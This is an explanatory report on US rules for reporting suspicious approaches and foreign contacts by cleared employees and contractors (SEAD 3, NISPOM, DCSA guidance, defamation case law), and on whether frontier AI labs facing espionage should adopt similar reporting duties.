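# Reporting Suspicious and Foreign Contacts: The Rules, Why Employees Report, and Whether AI Labs Should Require It

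## What is a suspicious-contact report?

A suspicious contact report (SCR) describes an approach that suggests someone is trying to get protected information, or access to it, through an employee. The term comes from the US defense industry, where companies with government approval to do classified work, known as cleared contractors, must send these reports to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that oversees most of these companies. The person behind the approach may work for a foreign intelligence service or a competitor, or may be a harmless stranger who asks clumsy questions. Employees must report the approach even though they rarely know which of these it is.

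### A consulting offer

This case is invented, but the pattern is common. An engineer designs cooling systems for airborne radar at a cleared contractor. She holds a security clearance, which is the government's decision that she may have access to classified information. An associate at a consulting firm writes to her private email address and says that a client, an investor the associate can't name, would pay $400 for an hour on the phone about the market for gallium nitride amplifiers, the parts that boost a modern radar's signal. She takes the call one evening. The caller asks why the industry moved to gallium nitride and which firms make the parts. The answers are in any textbook or trade magazine.

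Two weeks later the associate calls again, for the same pay rate, to ask why the amplifiers overheat and which cooling methods engineers prefer. She could answer from conference talks, and mostly does. She then receives a written questionnaire that pays $1,500. Eight of its ten questions are similar. The other two ask at what temperature "current airborne programs" hold their amplifiers, and which cooling supplier recently failed a qualification test. She knows both answers only from her job. When she hesitates, the associate replies that a rough range would be fine.

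From where she sits, very little of this looks like spying. Selling an hour of a specialist's time is a legal trade, the fee is plausible, and each question is only slightly narrower than the one before. There is no moment at which a polite business contact visibly turns into something else. Foreign collectors do use this cover: DCSA (2026) put 21% of the collection attempts that cleared industry reported under "exploitation of experts", its category for paid consultations and requests to specialists. (That is a share of reported attempts. It gives no idea how many consulting offers are hostile, and the great majority may well be genuine.)

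Her employer knows even less. The email went to a private account, the calls to her own phone and the money to her own bank, so the company's network monitoring can't detect any of it. Unless she reports it, the company has no reason to think anything happened. She can't tell whether six colleagues got the same email, but her security office could find out in a morning.

Once the engineer reports the contact, the security team can warn the other radar engineers, giving them the consulting firm's name and the general subject of its questions. It can also link approaches that look trivial one at a time. Suppose an antenna designer in the same building took a similar call in March, and an engineer at the cooling supplier got a questionnaire about test failures. None of the three gave away much, but together the questions outline one component of one radar, which is good reason to think a single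 customer is behind them. The team can also call the FBI, which, unlike an employer, has legal powers to find out who is paying the consulting firm. Finally, the team can tell the engineer to stop replying and keep the messages, and work out with her whether she has already said too much.

All of this depends on someone writing down the contact and passing the report on. In a briefing, the Florida Industrial Security Working Group (FISWG) reminded contractors' security staff that they may be the government's "first, last, and only opportunity" to get the information an employee brings them.

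After the first email, she had almost nothing to report, though a warning then would have helped her colleagues most. After the questionnaire, she had real evidence, but she had also taken $800 from the sender. DCSA favors early reporting. It urges contractors to scrutinize unsolicited contact and encourage staff to report proactively, which means accepting many reports about people who turn out to be who they claimed to be.

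### Two different duties

People who argue about "contact reporting" often have different duties in mind. US rules contain two, and they rest on different reasons.

A suspicious-approach duty requires someone to report a contact because of what the other person did or asked. *Reporting requirements*, a section of the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM) in the Code of Federal Regulations, places this duty on cleared contractors. They must report efforts "by any individual, regardless of nationality" to get unauthorized access to classified information or to elicit information from a cleared employee. They must also report any contact that suggests a foreign intelligence service may be trying to exploit a cleared employee. To elicit information here means to draw it out through conversation that seems to be about something else.

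A foreign-contact duty requires people to report certain relationships with foreign nationals even when nothing suspicious has happened. The main American example is in Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3). In it, the Security Executive Agent (2017), who sets the government's clearance rules, lists what clearance holders must report about themselves and others. Among other things, they must report any continuing association with a foreign national that involves affection, personal obligation or intimacy, and any contact with a foreign national that involves an exchange of personal information. A foreign national here is anyone who is not a US citizen or national.

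Either duty can apply to the radar engineer without the other. If she knows that the consulting associate is an American citizen in Ohio, only the suspicious-approach duty covers the questionnaire. She might also have a close friend from graduate school, a Brazilian citizen, whom she calls every Sunday to talk about their children. If he has never asked about radar, only the foreign-contact duty covers that friendship.

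Both apply if the friend mentions that his cousin's company would pay well for cooling data from her current program. She should have reported the friendship long ago because it is close. The request needs a separate report because it hadn't happened when she made the first one.

Many contacts with foreigners fall under neither. SEAD 3 exempts limited or casual public contact. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) says in a Q&A about the directive that clearance holders needn't ask people they meet at conferences about their citizenship unless the contact becomes close and continuing.

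Suspicious-contact reports and foreign-contact reports are easy to confuse because SEAD 3 requires both. Apart from following its rules on foreign relationships, clearance holders must report attempted elicitation, blackmail, coercion and enticement. A suspicious-contact report describes an attempt, while a foreign-contact report describes a person in the employee's life, and the Security Executive Agent wants different details for each. For an attempted elicitation, it asks for the date, the people involved, the method of contact, the electronic address and the type of information sought, but not citizenship. For a continuing association with a foreign national, it lists citizenship second, right after the name, followed by the person's occupation, the nature of the relationship and how often the two are in touch.

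The wording also differs in a way that matters to companies whose secrets are commercial. SEAD 3's item on elicitation covers classified information and other information that the law specifically prohibits disclosing. The contractor rule in the Code of Federal Regulations has no such limit when someone tries to elicit information from a cleared employee. If the test result is only a business secret, the question about the supplier's failed test may therefore fall under the contractor rule but not SEAD 3.

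A duty to report suspicious approaches works only if the employee notices that something is off, and a skilled collector puts most of his effort into making sure she doesn't. A duty to report foreign contacts gives the security office a record of relationships that someone might use to pressure her, before anyone has tried, and it doesn't require her to judge whether a contact is suspicious. But many of the reported contacts are ordinary ones, such as spouses, in-laws and old friends, and the work of reporting falls hardest on people with family abroad, whether or not a spy has ever taken an interest in them.

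### From the employee to the agency

The engineer takes her report to the facility security officer (FSO), the employee who runs the security program at a contractor's site. The contractor rule requires the company to have internal procedures that make cleared staff aware of what they must report to the FSO. The FSO may have a whole department at a large firm, or may do the job alongside other duties at a small one.

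The FSO then passes the report to the government. *Reporting Suspicious Contacts*, a web page from DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service (DSS), set out the route. The employee tells the FSO, who tells either the agency's local industrial security representative or its local counterintelligence specialist. The representative deals with the company on general security matters, while the specialist deals with foreign spying.

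More serious cases also go to the FBI. A contractor that learns of actual, probable or possible espionage at any of its locations must promptly send a written report to the nearest FBI field office and a copy to its overseeing agency. It can make the first report by phone, but it must follow up in writing regardless of what the FBI decides to do. The FBI investigates espionage as a crime, while DCSA oversees contractors and looks for patterns across them. The radar engineer's questionnaire would therefore certainly go to DCSA, and it would also go to the FBI if the FSO thought a foreign intelligence service might be behind the client.

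Analysts at DCSA sort the reports they receive. In Air University's *Agency protects DOD classified work from adversaries*, an agency official said that DCSA receives about 30,000 suspicious contacts a year and distills them into 4,000 or 5,000 "credible reports of enemy activity", or roughly one in six to one in eight. Some of the rest may also be real attempts that left too little evidence to judge.

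Because DCSA sorts the reports it receives, "SCR" can mean either any report a contractor submits or only one that DCSA counts after assessing it. An edition of *Targeting U.S. Technologies*, DCSA's yearly analysis of foreign targeting, counted 6,026 SCRs from about 13,000 cleared facilities in fiscal 2018. It included only reports whose indicators made it at least an even chance that someone had tried to get unauthorized access to sensitive or classified information or technology, or to compromise a cleared employee. That figure therefore can't be used as the number of reports contractors submitted.

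The company hears back less regularly. DCSA warns contractors of threats and works with the FBI on arrests. It also inspects the companies that report to it. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a study by Congress's audit office, counted more than 4,600 DCSA security reviews in fiscal 2025. An FSO who sends in a report is therefore writing to the firm's own inspector, and may think about how the report will look. The government also helps companies that aren't contractors guard against foreign spies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*, reported that military investigators say they help companies do this, while some executives say the help is often one-sided.

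### Why the question reaches AI labs

The rules described so far concern classified information, which SEAD 3 defines as information that the government has formally determined to need protection under an executive order or the Atomic Energy Act. The most valuable secrets of a frontier AI lab (a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models) are mostly trade secrets instead, such as training methods and model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Most people who work with these secrets hold no clearance, so neither duty applies to them.

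A classified contract changes this only in part. The rule on suspicious contacts covers cleared employees and cleared facilities. If a lab had a small cleared team, it would have to report a stranger who tried to elicit information from a member of that team. If the stranger put the same questions to an uncleared researcher, who may well know more about the weights, the lab would have to tell the government only if the approach amounted to an attempt on the cleared facility or to possible espionage at one of the lab's sites.

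Yet the labs warn their staff about much the same approaches as defense contractors do. *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a *Wall Street Journal* story in Mint, described a scenario from OpenAI's security training in which a spy regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground, befriends an employee who is there with their own child, and asks about work during small talk. Anthropic and Google have given employees similar warnings. The same story covered the arrest of an OpenAI employee whom federal authorities charged with planting a recording device in a conference room. In announcing the arrest, the FBI's director called protecting AI secrets one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. The man's lawyer pointed out that the charge was illegal recording, not theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government, so the case is so far poor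 evidence of foreign recruitment.

Other signs point the same way. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in roughly the first ten months of 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024 (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). The head of Strider said that spies target big technology firms "in the same way" as countries (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*), though his company sells intelligence on state-backed theft and so has an interest in the threat being taken seriously. Hiring figures measure how worried a company is, not how often anyone approaches its staff, but companies don't usually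 spend this much on a threat they don't think is real.

The choice between the two duties would matter more to a lab than to a defense contractor because of the lab's workforce. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, as Mint noted, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. If a lab copied SEAD 3's foreign-contact duty word for word, an American researcher might have to report a friendship with a foreign colleague, and a Chinese researcher would have to report her parents. A suspicious-approach duty would require neither report, but it would cover the stranger at the playground if the employee recognized the questions as suspicious.

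## Which foreign contacts must a US clearance holder report?

SEAD 3 requires clearance holders to report three kinds of unofficial foreign contact: close continuing associations, exchanges of personal information (both described above), and any contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity. Most everyday dealings with foreigners fit none of these. The rule on personal information has caused the most confusion, because the directive doesn't define "personal information" and contractors waited four years for DCSA to explain how to interpret the rule.

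### Origin and reach

Before SEAD 3, the government's standard question about foreign contacts was on the SF-86, the questionnaire people complete when they apply for a clearance and again when investigators recheck them. It asks about "close and/or continuing contact" in the last seven years with foreign nationals to whom the applicant, or the applicant's spouse or live-in partner, has ties of affection, influence, common interests or obligation. A clearance holder who made a close foreign friend just after a check could go years without reporting the friendship, unless their agency asked sooner.

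SEAD 3 turned that periodic question into a continuing duty to report. Clearance holders must report a listed activity before they take part or, failing that, as soon as possible after it starts. Ashley Jones, in *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3*, a July 2026 guide on a jobs site for cleared workers, says the directive was signed on 14 December 2016. It took effect 180 days later, on 12 June 2017.

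The wording on contacts appears not to have changed since 2017. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders* still listed the same categories in almost the same words, and Ashley Jones was still working from the 2017 text. Agencies have changed the guidance they write under it.

The directive applies to people with access to classified information and to people in sensitive positions, which are jobs whose holders could do material harm to national security even without such access. It exempts the President, the Vice President, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices, federal judges appointed by the President and state governors. Cleared contractors had to comply from 24 August 2021, after the new NISPOM rule incorporated the directive. That rule defines a "covered individual" as a contractor employee who is eligible for access to classified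 information or whom the government is considering for eligibility, so an applicant may have to report a friendship with a foreign national before gaining access.

Agency heads can add duties and deadlines to SEAD 3's minimum requirements, and some do. Ashley Jones points out that the directive sets no number of days for reporting contacts, and that the "five business days" many guides quote is the deadline for reporting changes in travel plans. The NRC, however, requires most reports within five days of the event. A clearance holder therefore has to know her own agency's rules as well as the directive.

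### Intelligence services and close ties

The Security Executive Agent defines a foreign intelligence entity as any foreign organization or person known or suspected to conduct intelligence activities to acquire US information, influence US policy or disrupt US systems. The definition includes international terrorists. Even a single casual contact with such an entity must be reported, because the exemption for limited or casual public contact applies only when no other reporting duty does. If an employee chats with a man for ten minutes at a public concert and later learns that he works for his country's security service, she has to report the conversation. The report should cover the service involved, the names and dates, anything unusual, and how likely further contact is. The FSO enters it in the Pentagon's personnel security system and should also tell DCSA's counterintelligence agent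 directly.

Intelligence officers rarely identify themselves, so in practice the word "suspected" matters a great deal. This part of the foreign-contact duty overlaps with the duty to report suspicious approaches, and it has the same weakness of depending on the employee to notice something.

By contrast, an employee can usually tell when she has a continuing association. It depends on the nature of the relationship, so a friendship conducted entirely online counts as much as one conducted in person. The other person must be someone she knows to be a foreign national, and people often misjudge who is one. In its answers to contractors' questions, DCSA's *The NISPOM Rule* explains that a permanent resident with a green card is a foreign national, but a US citizen with a second nationality is not. After the first report, she must report again only if the contact changes significantly. The directive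 leaves it to agency heads to give examples of such a change.

SEAD 3 lets agencies decide how to handle foreign contact that is part of someone's official duties. DCSA's *Industrial Security Letter 2021-02* (2021), its guidance to contractors on the directive, exempts such contact from reporting if it happens solely for work and involves no bond of affection or obligation. It also exempts dealings that come only from living abroad for a job, such as paying rent and utilities. If a contact through official duties worries the FSO, the FSO must still file an incident report.

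The exemption matters most at companies with foreign owners or customers, where an employee might otherwise have to report many of her contacts. DCSA says she typically doesn't have to report colleagues at a foreign parent company unless the relationship goes beyond work.

### What counts as personal information?

A duty to report every exchange of personal information with a foreign national is very broad if taken literally. Sean Bigley, a lawyer for clearance holders and a former background investigator, objected in ClearanceJobs that nobody had defined the term. He listed ordinary events that seemed to qualify: paying a foreign vendor by credit card, swapping business cards on a trip abroad, and talking about families with other guests at a bed-and-breakfast. He also asked whether so many reports might make it harder to spot the few contacts that posed a real risk.

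Agencies' own notices could add to the worry. Nine days after the directive took effect, Heather Jones told Defense Logistics Agency staff and contractors in *Employees, contractors must now report all foreign travel, other activities* (2017) that they must report "all unofficial foreign travel and foreign contacts". A reader who stopped there would have missed the exemption for casual contact.

DCSA's 2021 letter gave contractors a test. An exchange of personal information is reportable only if all three of these hold:

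1. The employee knows the foreign national's name and nationality, either at the time of the exchange or afterwards.
2. The employee gave personal information that she wouldn't reasonably expect the public to have access to, and that she wouldn't willingly make public.
3. The contact recurs, or she expects it to.

In later answers to contractors, DCSA also excluded details that any customer must give to make a legal purchase, information that an employee shares on her employer's behalf, and whatever people tell each other "on the basis of being personable, not personal".

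This resolves Bigley's examples. The credit card payment is an ordinary purchase. A business card contains only information that its owner shares publicly. The employee will probably never again see the guests she met at the bed-and-breakfast, but if they keep in touch, she has to consider whether she has told them anything she would not tell a stranger.

DCSA added the requirement that contact recur; the directive covers "any contact". Contractors can safely rely on DCSA's version, because the NISPOM rule requires them to report in line with both SEAD 3 and DCSA's guidance. But the letter binds only the contractors that the Defense Department oversees. According to Ashley Jones, the State Department went further and told its people that an exchange of personal information alone needs no report. So if a diplomat and a defense engineer each talked weekly with the same foreign neighbor about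 their divorces, only the engineer would have to report it on this ground.

Under the second condition, oddly, an employee who posts publicly about her divorce and her children's school has less to report than a private colleague who tells one friend the same things. This makes some sense, because a spy could read the posts without befriending her. The first condition is easier to abuse, because clearance holders needn't ask conference acquaintances about their citizenship. An employee who prefers not to know a friend's nationality may go a long time without having to report the friendship.

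DCSA seems to have known that the letter left people unsure. It tells employees that "critical thinking" is necessary when a foreign colleague becomes more than a colleague, and under "Still confused?" it points them to an exercise for deciding whether they have a contact to report. The exercise can help people apply the test consistently, but it can't settle how private a piece of information is. Even DCSA's quick-reference sheet for contractors, the *SEAD 3 Industry Reporting Desktop Aid*, once had a row that marked official foreign contacts as reportable at every clearance level, though the letter exempts most of them. DCSA has since merged that row with the one for unofficial contacts and added links to further guidance.

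Bigley's complaint about two standards also stands. The SF-86 asks about ties of "influence" and "common interests", and neither phrase appears in SEAD 3's contact rule. A man who plays online chess every week with a Serbian and discusses only chess probably has nothing to report under the directive, but he might have to list his opponent on the form. On the whole, the letter made an unworkable rule usable for contractors, though it remains unclear whether they must report friends who are not quite close but know a good deal about them.

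### One engineer's five contacts

Suppose an engineer with Secret eligibility is spending a year in Munich on a US Air Force contract. She knows five people she might have to report.

A clearance holder living abroad for work doesn't have to report her German landlord, even though he has her bank details, her passport number and a letter from her employer. They deal with each other over rent and repairs. Her lease is an obligation to him, but DCSA exempts obligations that come only from living abroad for work. She would have to report him if he lent her money when her car broke down, because she would then have a personal obligation to him.

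Every other Saturday she hikes with an Austrian woman she met through an alpine club. On the trail she has talked about her father's dementia and her worries about paying for his care. She knows her friend's name and nationality, she wouldn't publish any of this, and they have another hike planned. All three parts of the test hold, so she must report the friendship even if she wouldn't call it a close one. (If the two had only ever discussed routes and boots, the answer would depend on whether a bond of affection had formed, and two honest people could disagree about that.)

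A clearance holder sat next to a Japanese researcher at a conference dinner. They swapped cards, compared their children's ages and haven't been in touch since. This contact is limited and casual, so she has nothing to report. Exchanging a few emails about his published paper wouldn't change that. If he asked about her program's unpublished results, she would have something to report, and his nationality would matter little.

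The recruiter's case is harder to judge because she knows little about him. He messages her on a networking site, says he works for a firm in Singapore, and offers her a job. She doesn't know his nationality and has told him nothing private, so the foreign-contact duty doesn't yet apply. If he asks which classified program she works on, she must report attempted elicitation, whatever his nationality. She must also report the contact if she suspects that an intelligence service is behind the account, even if she never replied.

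Her partner back in Ohio is an Indian citizen with a green card. He has lived in the United States for eighteen years and has never asked about her work. She must report him at any clearance level because he is a foreign national and the relationship is intimate. If he becomes a US citizen, he stops being a foreign contact. But she would still have to report him if they lived together and she held Top Secret eligibility.

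So she reports two of the five, and nobody suspects either of them of anything. The recruiter is the most likely of the five to be a spy, but as things stand she doesn't have to report him.

### Duties that depend on clearance level

The contact rules apply to all clearance holders, but other duties depend on the level of clearance. DCSA bases these duties on eligibility, so an engineer with Top Secret eligibility who works only on Secret material follows the stricter list. The table groups "L" and "Q", the clearances for nuclear information, with their equivalents.

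| What the employee must report | Secret, Confidential or "L" | Top Secret or "Q" |
|---|---|---|
| The three kinds of foreign contact | Yes | Yes |
| Unofficial foreign travel | Yes | Yes |
| Certain conduct of other clearance holders | Yes | Yes |
| Attempted elicitation, blackmail or coercion | Yes | Yes |
| Applying for foreign citizenship; holding or using a foreign passport for travel | Yes | Yes |
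| Foreign business involvement, bank accounts or property | No | Yes |
| Voting in a foreign election; adopting a non-US child | No | Yes |
| Marriage or a live-in partner, of any nationality | No | Yes |
| A foreign roommate for more than 30 days | No | Yes |
| An unusual gain of $10,000 or more | No | Yes |

An employee may still have to report something marked "no" in the table. Marriage is not on the Secret list, but a Secret holder who marries a foreigner must report the relationship as a continuing association that involves affection. A Top Secret holder must report any marriage, even to an American. The property rule covers timeshares abroad, but it covers a diversified fund only if the fund holds nothing but foreign property. An inheritance counts as an unusual gain, but DCSA explains that a $50,000 insurance payment for flood damage doesn't, because it only compensates for a loss.

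Travel produces the most paperwork. SEAD 3 requires an itinerary and approval before any unofficial foreign trip, but for defense contractors approval is close to automatic. Under the DCSA letter, a trip counts as approved once the employee has submitted her itinerary and the FSO has logged it, sent her the government's travel advice and, for certain countries, arranged a briefing. She must report changes to the itinerary, and unplanned day trips to Canada or Mexico, within five business days of returning. Only travel in direct support of a US government contract counts as official, so an engineer who flies to Seoul to see a commercial customer must report the trip, though she usually doesn't have to report her contact with the customer.

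Contractors complained that the travel rules were unclear, including about who approved a trip, according to the law firm Wiley's note *DoD Proposes Amendments to National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)*. The Defense Department admitted that it had underestimated what SEAD 3 would cost to carry out. It delayed travel reporting by contractors until August 2022 while it changed its computer system.

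### Reporting on colleagues

Clearance holders must also report certain behavior by other clearance holders. The Security Executive Agent's list includes unwillingness to follow security rules, unexplained affluence or excessive debt, alcohol abuse, illegal drug use, criminal conduct, and misuse of government property or systems. It includes apparent mental health problems only where there is reason to believe they may affect the person's ability to protect information. It also covers any other activity that raises doubts about whether someone should keep a clearance.

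The duty concerns only other covered individuals, so an engineer doesn't have to report the uncleared accountant who drinks at lunch. A colleague's foreign friends aren't on the list either, although the catch-all might reach a relationship that the colleague was hiding. DCSA describes the purpose fairly narrowly, as concern that the behavior may affect the protection of classified or legally protected information. Contractors must have a written procedure that explains how employees raise such concerns with the FSO. (What the company itself must then pass to the government is a separate duty.)

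This is a lot to expect of ordinary coworkers. They may see a colleague's new car without knowing that an inheritance paid for it, and few of them can tell whether someone is ill or just having a bad month. Some agencies ask for more. The NRC's list of things to report about others includes having a parent, sibling, spouse or child who lives in a country whose interests may be adverse to those of the United States. Read literally, that means reporting a colleague whose mother lives in Shanghai, even if neither of them has done anything wrong.

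### What happens to people who don't report

SEAD 3 itself sets no fine or criminal penalty, but failure to comply can lead to administrative action, up to losing eligibility for a clearance, which for many people means losing their job. The U.S. Army's *Army Implementation of Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3* warns that people who deliberately fail to report may face an adverse security action. It also bars commanders and security managers from mitigating reportable activities themselves, so a boss can't decide alone that a relationship is harmless.

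Failing to report a relationship can do more damage to a clearance than the relationship itself. A companion directive, SEAD 4, contains the guidelines by which the government grants and revokes clearances, and Ashley Jones notes that it treats failure to report an association with a foreign person as a separate security concern. She describes a 2024 decision by the Defense Department's appeal board for clearance cases. In 2018, the applicant told his employer in California about a relationship with a foreign woman, and that December he ended it on an FBI agent's recommendation. He later flew across the country to resume it, by which time he had a duty to report to a new employer in Virginia. The board found that resuming the relationship was "inarguably" a significant change. It upheld the denial of his clearance, partly because neither the FBI's knowledge nor his report to the old employer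 counted as a report to the new one.

That ruling is compatible with DCSA's advice that someone who works for several cleared contractors at once only has to report once, because the man had changed jobs and his circumstances had changed with them. But someone who had read that advice could easily make the same mistake.

SEAD 4 also counts prompt reporting in an employee's favor if anyone later questions the contact. Ashley Jones concludes that reporting is a small burden, just a form and a conversation when the contact turns out to be casual. That is probably right for the hiking friend. It is less certain for an employee whose close relative works for a foreign government, because the guidelines treat a foreign tie as a concern if someone could use it to manipulate or pressure her, even if she reports it promptly.

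## What must a cleared company do when an employee is approached?

Under *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*, a cleared company must report suspicious contacts to DCSA and possible espionage to the FBI. It must also report damaging information about its own cleared employees, so an engineer who tells her FSO about an approach can lead to a report that protects her, a report that puts her clearance at risk, or both.

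A cleared company must report an approach even when it knows little about it. Because the duty applies "regardless of nationality", the FSO doesn't have to find out who is behind a consulting firm before reporting its approach. The duty also covers attempts to get into a cleared facility "by any means", as well as questions put to staff. The rule sets no deadline for reporting suspicious contacts, but reports to the FBI must be prompt. Those reports cover espionage, sabotage, terrorism and subversive activities, and even "possible" espionage counts, so the FSO shouldn't wait for proof.

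### Sorting the report

Suppose the radar engineer from the invented consulting case takes the $1,500 questionnaire to her FSO the day it arrives, before answering any of it. The FSO first decides whether it is a suspicious contact, which it clearly is, because a stranger is offering a cleared employee money for details of a current program. He then considers whether the client could be a foreign intelligence service. If it could be, he also writes to the FBI.

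He also has to consider whether anything she has told him counts as adverse information about her. The rule defines this as information that reflects badly on a cleared employee's integrity or character, suggests that the employee may be less able to protect classified information, or suggests that the employee is an insider threat. In its 2021 letter, DCSA tells contractors to base these reports on SEAD 4's 13 guidelines for granting clearances. The engineer took $800 for talking about textbook material, then came forward when the questions changed. Most FSOs would probably treat that only as a suspicious contact.

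Suppose she answered all ten questions before she had doubts, and the temperature she gave is classified. The company must still report the suspicious contact, but it must also immediately open an inquiry into whether she compromised classified information. If the inquiry confirms that she did, the company promptly sends DCSA an initial report and later a final one. The final report gives her full name, her Social Security number, any earlier violations and the discipline she received. Her answers are almost certainly adverse information too.

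Each conclusion sends the report somewhere different. DISS, the Defense Information System for Security, is the Pentagon's database of clearance holders.

| What the FSO concludes | Who receives the report | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tried to elicit classified or legally protected information | DCSA, through DISS | "Incident" report |
| An employee had unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity | DCSA, through DISS, and its counterintelligence agent directly | Ordinary report |
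| Someone tried to elicit other information from a cleared employee | DCSA's local security representative or counterintelligence specialist | Suspicious contact report |
| The company has adverse information about an employee | DCSA, through DISS | "Incident" report |
| Someone lost or compromised classified information | DCSA, which notifies the government customer | Initial and final reports |
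| Espionage is possible | The nearest FBI field office, with a copy to DCSA | Written report |

Oddly, an FSO must enter an "incident" in DISS when a stranger tries to get classified information from a blameless employee (the first row). Arrests, bankruptcies and treatment for drug use get the same type of entry, while a close friendship with a foreign national needs only an ordinary report. The label doesn't mean that the employee did anything wrong, and whoever reads the entry should see that. But this may not reassure an engineer who learns that her report went into the clearance database as an incident.

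The third row gives the older reporting route, which DCSA's predecessor described. DCSA wrote the 2021 letter to explain adverse information and SEAD 3, not the company's separate duty to report suspicious contacts. So there is some room for judgment about whether an approach belongs in an employee's DISS record, particularly when the questions were about business secrets.

### Why the difference matters to the employee

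A suspicious contact report is about the person who approached the employee, while an adverse information report is about the employee herself, and the government can use it to reconsider her clearance. The company must report the adverse information it has learned about her even if she resigns. If she works at a government site, the company must also give a copy of the report to the security office there.

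*§ 117.7 Procedures*, another section of the NISPOM rule, requires every cleared company to run an insider threat program, which gathers signs that an employee may be a danger to classified information. The facility security officer (FSO), who also receives employees' reports of approaches, may run that program, and if someone else does, the FSO must be an "integral member" of it. There is a practical reason to combine the two jobs, since an employee whom a foreign service is cultivating may go from victim to source within months, and someone who sees only half the record could miss the change. But it also means that an employee can't tell the FSO about an approach without telling a member of the program that watches for disloyal staff.

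The company could also discipline an employee who should have reported an approach and didn't, because contractors must have policies for disciplining employees who break the NISPOM rule. They must track violations to spot patterns of carelessness, and they must apply a "graduated scale" of penalties for violations and negligence. The rule doesn't specify the steps, though DCSA may suggest examples. In the final report on a violation, the company must state whether the employee deliberately disregarded the rules, was negligent, or showed a pattern of poor judgment. A graduated scale should help an employee who made one small mistake and admitted it, but it doesn't bind the government, which decides separately whether she keeps her clearance.

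How much an FSO reports depends partly on temperament. ClearanceJobs (2015) complained that employers lacked clear guidance on what counted as adverse information, that some reported too much, and that some reports were plainly retaliatory. DCSA refers to the 13 guidelines in SEAD 4, which gives FSOs a common list. But FSOs often have to judge a single awkward conversation using guidelines that help officials assess a whole person.

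### Rumors and confidential sources

Under the rule, contractors may not base reports about employees on "rumor or innuendo". If a colleague says at lunch that the engineer is "selling secrets", the FSO can't just pass that on to DCSA as adverse information. He can ask the colleague what he saw and ask the engineer about the claim.

The ban appears only in the paragraph on adverse information. The paragraph on the FBI has no such limit, and "possible" espionage is a low threshold. If the colleague adds that he saw her send a cooling diagram to a private address, the FSO has more than a rumor and probably has to call the FBI before he knows whether the diagram was sensitive.

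The reporting standard has changed since 1962, when contractors had to report every suspected compromise of classified information. According to *Gulati v. Zuckerman* (1989), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the manual in force by the late 1980s required contractors to report adverse information only if they had "confirmed" it as fact. Contractors who were in doubt were to send the information to the government's clearance office. Today's rule is somewhere between the two, since companies must report any adverse information that comes to their attention, confirmed or not, as long as it is more than gossip.

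The confidentiality provisions mainly protect the person who gives the information. A company must mark any report that contains information someone submitted in confidence. If the subject of a report asks for her file, the Privacy Act lets the government withhold the name of a source to whom it expressly promised confidentiality, so the colleague who reported the engineer may stay anonymous. § 117.8 has no similar provision to keep the engineer's own account of an approach from the officials who decide on her clearance.

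Employees can also report security irregularities directly to federal agencies, which run hotlines that contractor staff can use "without fear of reprisal". Companies must tell all their personnel about these hotlines, but the government encourages employees to use the company's own channels first.

### Becker v. Philco

An employee who loses her job over a false report usually can't sue her employer for defamation. The NISPOM rule cites the case that established this, *Becker v. Philco Corporation*, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit decided in 1967.

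Leo Becker and James Taglia did classified work for Philco, a defense contractor. In the summer of 1962, by their account, a disgruntled former employee accused them of compromising classified information. Philco's security officer investigated, and the company told both men of the accusation and let them respond. Philco then reported the matter to the Defense Department, which suspended the men's clearances pending a hearing. Philco no longer had any use for them without clearances, and by January 1963 they had lost their jobs.

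The two men sued Philco for libel. The trial court had decided the case without a trial, so the appeals court had to assume that the report was false. It also assumed, as the men claimed, that Philco had cut down an internal memo that originally cleared them. It still ruled for Philco, holding that the company had an absolute privilege, which protects a speaker even if the statement is false and malicious. Philco's contract required it to report every suspicion immediately and left it no discretion. Philco had also sent the report confidentially, within the government. A federal agency in that position would have been immune, and the court thought a company entrusted with the government's secrets should be too.

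The court did not decide whether the suspensions were right or whether the two men had any other remedy. It presumed that the Defense Department's own hearings were the way to correct mistakes, but that was of limited help to the men, who had lost their jobs before any hearing decided their case.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, over the objections of two justices. Chief Justice Warren wrote that the case affected the rights of "millions of workers". He pointed out that even a public official can win damages for a false statement made with "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew it was false or didn't care whether it was. But Becker and Taglia couldn't recover from a private company even if they proved that.

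Later courts have extended the protection. In *Sember v. Booz Allen Hamilton Engineering Services, LLC et al* (2017), an engineer had copied work data to his own hard drive. After a jury acquitted him of stealing government property, he sued his former employer for failing to train him to handle the data. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio dismissed the case because the harm he alleged came from the company's report to the government. The decision is a weaker precedent because the engineer hadn't contested the immunity argument. Quoting *Gulati*, the judge explained that contractors need immunity because they will censor themselves if they fear expensive lawsuits, and because federal investigators, not contractors, should sort true reports from false ones.

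Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *No Defamation Liability for Statements made to FBI During Background Check* says the immunity applies in "most (but not all) cases" when contractors talk to government investigators. The NISPOM rule itself mentions only government-required communications that the contractor makes to a federal agency, so an FSO who repeated the accusation to a rival employer couldn't rely on that wording.

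*Baran v. ASRC Federal*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, shows how one entry can harm an employee. Anna Baran's employer fired her in 2013 after a coworker said she had threatened to shoot three supervisors, which she denied. The FSO recorded the episode in the clearance database that preceded DISS. Prosecutors later dropped the charges and a court expunged her record, but the entry didn't mention either. She said it led another company to withdraw a job offer. In 2019 a jury found the entry false and defamatory and awarded her $3.5 million. The judge set the award aside because New Jersey law required her to sue within a year of the FSO completing the entry, and she had sued later than that. She said she hadn't known about the entry until August 2014.

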